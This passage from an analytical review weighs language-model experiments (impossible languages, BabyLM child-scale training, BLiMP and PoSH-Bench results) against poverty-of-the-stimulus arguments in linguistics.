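The strongest evidence against Kallini and colleagues comes from *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025). They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but full reversal and exchanging the first and third words each did so for only two.

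Ziv and colleagues also found that perplexity varied more between languages than between versions of the same language. That comparison counts against Turkish, but it is weak evidence about impossible languages. The 28 out of 54 result is harder to dismiss. Still, it gives a tiny difference as much weight as a large one, and the computing time they report implies only one training run per version. They also divided words into tokens differently from the earlier studies and, unlike those studies, did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They admit that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a sound measure of learnability shouldn't be so fragile. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own negative result.

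### Larger models

Jia and colleagues asked whether the difficulty disappears in larger models. They took Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, and trained them further on altered English. The table gives the percentage by which each altered version's perplexity exceeded its control's, rounded to whole numbers.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
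|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84 | 92 | 39 |
| Length-based shuffle | 58 | 37 | 17 |
| Every second token first | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Partial reversal | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Word hop | 33 | 13 | 1 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, so they can master any alteration that leaves the meaning recoverable. Randomly shuffling the words can make the meaning unrecoverable, because it erases the difference between "the earth revolves around the sun" and "the sun revolves around the earth."

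The figures fit Chomsky's claim better than those for GPT-2 alone, but size may not be the reason. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had a word-hop gap of only 2%, far below that of a Llama model six times its size. More importantly, these models had already been trained on English and had to learn a code for it, which is closer to an adult learning Pig Latin than to a child learning a first language. The experiment therefore doesn't show how easily a large model would learn word hop from scratch.

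*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), another follow-up, also found that GPT-2 small did better on natural text. The model's final loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was 0.83 on natural text, 1.63 on text with an artificial negation rule, and 1.81 on reversed text. The much higher loss on reversed text conflicts with the earlier GPT-2 results, but it is weak evidence because each condition was run only once.

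### Are only random languages hard?

Bowers and Mitchell return to the subject in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article. They argue that models learn many impossible languages about as easily as real ones, and that the hard ones are merely random or more complex. A random shuffle contains no word order to learn. A length-based shuffle amounts to a different random language for each sentence length. Yang and colleagues add that the length-based shuffle is also hard because a model that reads from left to right cannot determine in advance how long the sentence will be, and therefore which order applies.

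Bowers and Mitchell say that Kallini and colleagues reported two languages that were harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that all the impossible languages were harder. They disclose that they co-wrote the Kallini study, and they are right about its results. But several of the differences were small, which is Bowers and Mitchell's main point. Word hop is awkward for both sides because it is neither random nor very complex, yet GPT-2 predicted its markers less well. Hunter's objection leaves open whether counting was the cause.

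Bowers and Mitchell also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They infer that a model's failures on impossible languages are to be expected, while its successes on them refute it as a model of human learning. The theorems mean that every learner has some inductive bias, despite the word "biasless" in Ziv and colleagues' title. Chemla, who co-wrote that paper, and Ryan Nefdt had argued against the idea of bias-free networks in *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024). But the theorems don't determine which data a learner will do badly on. If a model's failures coincided with the gaps in human languages, that would be informative, even though it had to fail somewhere.

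Futrell and Mahowald argue that a model can be useful even if it can learn impossible languages, because people may be able to learn them too. They cite *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, for which Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers real rules from Italian or Japanese, along with invented rules that used the same words but broke principles that generativists consider universal. According to Futrell and Mahowald, the participants learned the impossible Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real Italian.

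Musso and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in Broca's area, a region involved in grammar, increased over time only when people were learning real rules. This supports a reply that Hunter anticipates, that adults in a simple experiment can learn a counting rule by using other mental abilities, as they would with a puzzle. People can therefore perform equally well on both kinds of rule without treating them alike, and so might models. Inside the networks, however, Mitchell and Bowers found largely shared connections for natural and unnatural structures, and Kallini and colleagues found the same mechanism in word hop and its control. Brain regions and network layers are hard to compare, but neither study found the kind of separation that Musso and colleagues saw in people.

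Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, would rather use the models as research tools than reach a single verdict on them. Researchers can train a model on an impossible language, whereas raising children on one would be unethical. Kallini and Potts propose to train models on matched pairs of languages, work out which biases explain the results, and state how those biases might correspond to human ones. Researchers would then redesign the models to separate possible from impossible languages better, and repeat the process. For example, they might strengthen the models' preference for locality by limiting their memory for long stretches of text, which is currently almost perfect. Kallini and Potts also ask what class of models would capture the contrast in Hunter's pairs.

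Adjusting a model until it rejects impossible languages is a sensible way to find out which biases would be enough to make it do so. But the more researchers adjust the model, the less its success shows that a preference for possible languages arises without anyone building it in.

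## Training models on as much language as a child hears

Most three-year-olds know fewer than a thousand words, but their sentences largely follow the grammar of the people around them. Kodner and colleagues estimate that these children hear at most ten million words a year. GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from 300 billion tokens. No child hears a thousandth of that, so GPT-3's fluency can't show that a child's input is rich enough to teach grammar. Researchers have therefore begun to train models on child-scale data, which is roughly as much language as a child hears, usually 10 to 100 million words.

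### How much children hear

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how many words children hear in their first five years, which range from 6 to 60 million. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses a rate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by age 13. Large models learn from trillions of words. Meta's Llama 2, for example, learned from two trillion tokens, about 40,000 times the 50 million words a child might hear by age five.

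Even 100 million words is a generous amount. Kodner and colleagues point out that English-speaking children master verb endings, agreement and many of the main sentence patterns within three or four years, after hearing about a third as many words.

They also doubt that a model's success with less text would help their opponents. They think a model would need a strong inductive bias to learn from so little data, and they ask what such biases are "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". But a general preference for simple patterns, or for nearby words, is not specific to language. If a network with only such preferences learned English grammar from 30 million words, the poverty of the stimulus argument would be seriously weakened.

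### The BabyLM challenge

In 2023 Kodner and colleagues saw little sign that engineers would start training models on small amounts of text. That year Warstadt and other computational linguists held the first BabyLM challenge, a competition to train the best model on a limited amount of text, and received 31 papers. The competition is now annual. Entrants may use up to 100 million words or, in a smaller category, 10 million. A child hears about 10 million words in the first two to five years.

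The organisers' text for 2023 only partly resembled what children hear. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, mostly from film subtitles, and the rest included Wikipedia and books. Speech addressed to children made up only 5% of the whole, but by 2025 the organisers had raised that share to 29%.

In the first round, minimal pairs counted for half of an entry's score. Most of the pairs came from BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering agreement, pronouns, questions and other areas of English grammar. Language-understanding tasks, for which entrants gave their models extra training, counted for 30%. The remaining 20% came from a test of whether a model's generalisations rely on grammatical features, such as the presence of an adjective, rather than superficial ones, such as the presence of the word "the".

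The BLiMP scores in the table are percentages, taken from Warstadt and colleagues and from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

| Model | Training text | Limit on passes over the text | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million words | none | 80 |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 100 million words | none | 85 |
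| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million words | none | 86 |
| AMLM, 2025 winner | 10 million words | 10 | 71 |
| Simple Diffusion, 2025 winner | 100 million words | 10 | 77 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | – | 84 |
| People | – | – | about 89 |

Warstadt and colleagues concluded from the first round that models would probably match people within a few years, and that the best BLiMP scores reflected genuine grammatical generalisations. A model trained on 100 million words had beaten Llama 2, which was trained on 20,000 times as much text. This is the best result so far for those who think realistic input can teach most of grammar.

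However, ELC-BERT had gone through the larger text more than 450 times and the smaller one more than 2,000 times, which for the smaller text came to some 20 billion words. The organisers had allowed repetition partly because people replay memories, but they conceded that hundreds of passes were not plausible for a child. In 2025 they limited training to ten passes. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that more passes had improved scores the year before, which favoured teams with more computing power.

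The 2025 winners scored much lower on BLiMP. The limit is a likely reason, but the winners also had different designs, the organisers had rewritten the testing software, and BLiMP was only one of several tests. Another weakness of the 2024 result is the training text. Entrants could by then choose their own, and GPT-BERT's developers took a third of theirs from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model. Only about 10% of the words were speech to children.

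Attempts to make training more like a child's experience have mostly produced disappointing results. In 2023 the most popular idea was to present easy sentences before hard ones, which rarely helped. Adding pictures or sound did not reliably help either. The most successful entrants changed the network's architecture or its training task. The winners in the table also learned by filling in hidden words, often with the words on both sides visible, whereas a listener hears words in order. GPT-2, which predicts only the next word, scored 75 after ten passes through 100 million words.

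Recent rounds have put more weight on how closely models resemble people. In 2025 the organisers began to compare models' surprisal with human reading times, and the order in which models learn words with the order in which children learn them. Both comparisons remain in the 2026 tests, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the 2026 round also has a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

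### High scores without grammar

A model can pass many of BLiMP's tests without learning anything about sentence structure. Kodner and colleagues found that in two-thirds of its subject-verb pairs, the subject is right next to the verb. In the other third, another noun comes between them, but the subject is still the first noun. A model that made every verb agree with the first noun would get all of these pairs right.

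In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, including Kodner, pursued this systematically by writing a simple rule for each set of pairs that looked only at particular words or their positions. The rules scored 84% on BLiMP, as much as Llama 2. They scored 94% on Zorro, a similar test with a child's vocabulary, where one set could be solved just by choosing the sentence whose third-last word was "the". A score in the eighties is therefore not enough to establish that a model has learned grammar. The researchers could see the test when they wrote the rules, however, so the result doesn't show that networks rely on such tricks.

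They recommend a different test set, LI-Adger, which other linguists assembled from 300 types of sentence in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 in Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Each type has eight versions with different words, and many people had rated them all. The sentences from Adger's book include "It seems that Melissa is happy", "Melissa seems to be happy" and the ungrammatical "Melissa seems that is happy". People rated these 1.00, 1.20 and −1.14, on a scale where zero is an average rating.

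Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs and tested several models on them. One was BabyBERTa, a small network with several versions, including one trained on about five million words of speech to children. All the models fell further short of people than models do on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, did about as well as the BabyBERTa versions after the researchers corrected for sentence length and word frequency. It also came close to a larger network trained on ten million words.

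The comparison favors the trigram model, which was trained on 100 million words, twenty times as many as the BabyBERTa trained on speech to children. It is also somewhat unclear which answers are right. *Linguistic Inquiry* listed "Sarah accurately counted the change" as ungrammatical, but people rated it 1.21 and "Sarah counted the change accurately" 1.23. A model that preferred the first sentence would lose a point for disagreeing with a linguist, even though ordinary speakers rated the two almost equally.

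A second measure avoids this problem. If a judgment depends on structure, it should change little when the words change. Across the eight versions of a sentence type, the standard deviation averaged 0.29 for people's ratings and between 0.45 and 0.55 for the neural models' scores, so the models depended more on the particular words. But the trigram model's uncorrected scores had a standard deviation of only 0.33, closer to people's than any neural model's, although nobody thinks a trigram model knows grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues conclude that a good result on one test isn't enough to call a model humanlike.

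Training on more text did not by itself bring close agreement with people, at least in older models. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) compared GPT-2, BERT and XLNet with people's ratings of 100 sentences from Adger's textbook and found correlations between 0.45 and 0.58.

These arguments reflect a disagreement about what a model's successes and failures mean. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in 2022 that successes are more informative. If a model with no advantage over a child learns a rule, the rule is learnable from such input, whereas a failure may only mean that the model is badly designed. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a trigram model would be as suitable a model of acquisition as BabyBERTa. They are right that a success is only as informative as the test. But if a model with no advantage over a child passed a test without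 shortcuts, that would still prove the rule is learnable from such input, even if the model worked quite differently from a child.

### Yes/no questions and other hard cases

BLiMP mostly covers patterns that turn up in any large text, not the rare cases behind the poverty of the stimulus argument. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested the classic case, English yes/no questions, in 2023. According to Bazin and colleagues, Yedetore's team trained a transformer and a recurrent network on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a database of conversations with children. They then trained the networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the hierarchical rule and a rule based on word order. Finally, they tested the networks on sentences for which the two rules give different questions. For "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike", the hierarchical rule gives a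 question beginning with "Does", while the word-order rule gives one beginning with "Doesn't".

The transformer preferred the hierarchical answer in 26% of cases and the recurrent network in 15%. Both therefore favoured the word-order rule that children avoid, as generativists would predict. The networks that Ahuja and colleagues trained did favour structure over word order, but they learned from artificial English-like text rather than real conversation.

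Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir gave the same two networks a harder problem. "Which article did you file without reading?" has two gaps, one after "file" and one after "reading", and "which article" fills both. The sentence becomes ungrammatical if "the report" fills the first gap, as in "Which article did you file the report without reading?" On thousands of such pairs, the transformer was right 31% of the time and the recurrent network 49%. With "and" in place of "without", as in "Which article did you file and read?", the scores were 69% and 21%. The 69% is well above chance, but Bazin and colleagues count all four scores as failures.

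Yang and colleagues designed a broader test, PoSH-Bench, to find out whether models can learn such rules without direct examples. They began with texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words, made up of three-quarters transcribed speech and one-quarter simple written English. They removed every sentence that would directly support the right rule over the wrong one. These were about 0.2% of sentences for yes/no questions and less than 0.1% for reflexives such as "herself". They trained each type of neural network three times on each text and tested it on 4,500 minimal pairs made of common words. To check whether the missing sentences mattered, they put such sentences back at their natural rate and trained the networks again.

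The pairs covered four areas of grammar:

- yes/no questions: "Can the man the boy did see explain?" against "Did the man the boy see can explain?"
- islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- reflexives: "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself"
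- "wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The next table gives the percentage of correct choices. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four. The 100-million-word text still contained the direct examples. The last column comes from earlier studies of children aged four to six and a half.

| Area | 5-gram, 50 million | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | Children |
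|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 57 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 80 |
| Islands | 61 | 68 | 72 | 82 | 78–93 |
| Reflexives | 43 | 53 | 65 | 73 | 89 |
| "Wanna" | 75 | 78 | 85 | 92 | – |

The children had to produce sentences or act them out, so their scores are only a rough guide. Yang and colleagues stress that the transformer, trained on ten million words with no direct examples, scored above chance in all four areas. They take this as evidence against the claim that only innate syntax makes such learning possible. The evidence is good for islands and reflexives, because the transformer improved with more text and clearly outperformed the 5-gram model. It is less convincing for "wanna", because the 5-gram model, which uses only short strings of words, did nearly as well.

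The transformer learned almost nothing about yes/no questions, and training it on more text did not help. With the direct examples restored, it still scored 54% at 50 million words. This is a problem for the usage-based side, because the model had the evidence and didn't use it. But GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored above 90% on every type of pair in the benchmark, so the transformer's failure doesn't show that the rule is unlearnable from text. The difficulty lies in learning it from only as much language as a child hears.

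Yang and colleagues tested whether three kinds of built-in syntax could make up the difference with ten million words of training. They trained one network first on nested brackets, steered another's attention along the grammatical links between words, and made a third favour recent words early in training. The grammatical links brought the largest gains on BLiMP and similar tests. On PoSH-Bench the gains were smaller and varied across areas. These results don't support universal grammar by default, although a different kind of built-in syntax might do better.

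Other evidence suggests that models can learn a rare pattern from more common ones. In a 2024 experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed a rare construction, such as "a beautiful five days", from a training text. Models still partly learned it from related constructions. The generativist argument depends on the assumption that learners have no useful evidence for a rule without direct examples of it, and this experiment shows that the assumption can be wrong. However, the construction is a peculiarity of English, not one of the principles that generativists consider universal.

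Bazin and colleagues conclude from the whole body of work that small models have neither refuted nor proved the poverty of the stimulus argument, which is a fair reading of the scores.

### Do small models learn as children do?

Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 61% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, after training on 4.3 million words of either Wikipedia or CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children. They infer that models and children process language differently, since a model that learned as children do might be expected to do better with speech to children than with an encyclopedia. The inference is shaky because researchers disagree about how much child-directed speech matters to children. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, for example, adults rarely address young children, but the children still learn to talk.

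Comparing how children and models learn over time is a better test. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that children learn the rule "add -ed" at about three, when they know about 300 verbs. A neural network built to produce English past tenses needed more than 3,000 verbs to learn it.

Children also say things they have not heard from adults. Kodner and colleagues cite studies in which children regularised irregular forms, as in "feeled" for "felt", about 5 to 10% of the time, often after having used the correct form. The opposite error, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", occurred in only 0.2% of cases in English. Neural networks have repeatedly failed to reproduce this imbalance or children's temporary decline in accuracy, even when the networks' overall accuracy was high. Usage-based linguists can account for overgeneralising itself, since they expect learners to extend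 frequent patterns. But children extend the regular pattern even in languages where it isn't the most frequent one, while the networks follow frequency too closely. Most of this evidence comes from networks that learned lists of verb forms, so it may not apply to models trained on whole conversations.

Homesign, which Adger cites, departs further from the input. Deaf children invent these systems with no language to learn from, so training a model on less text cannot reproduce homesign. Usage-based linguists could answer that the children do have people around them and things they want to say, which a text-only model lacks. To test this, researchers would need models that start without a language and have a reason to communicate.
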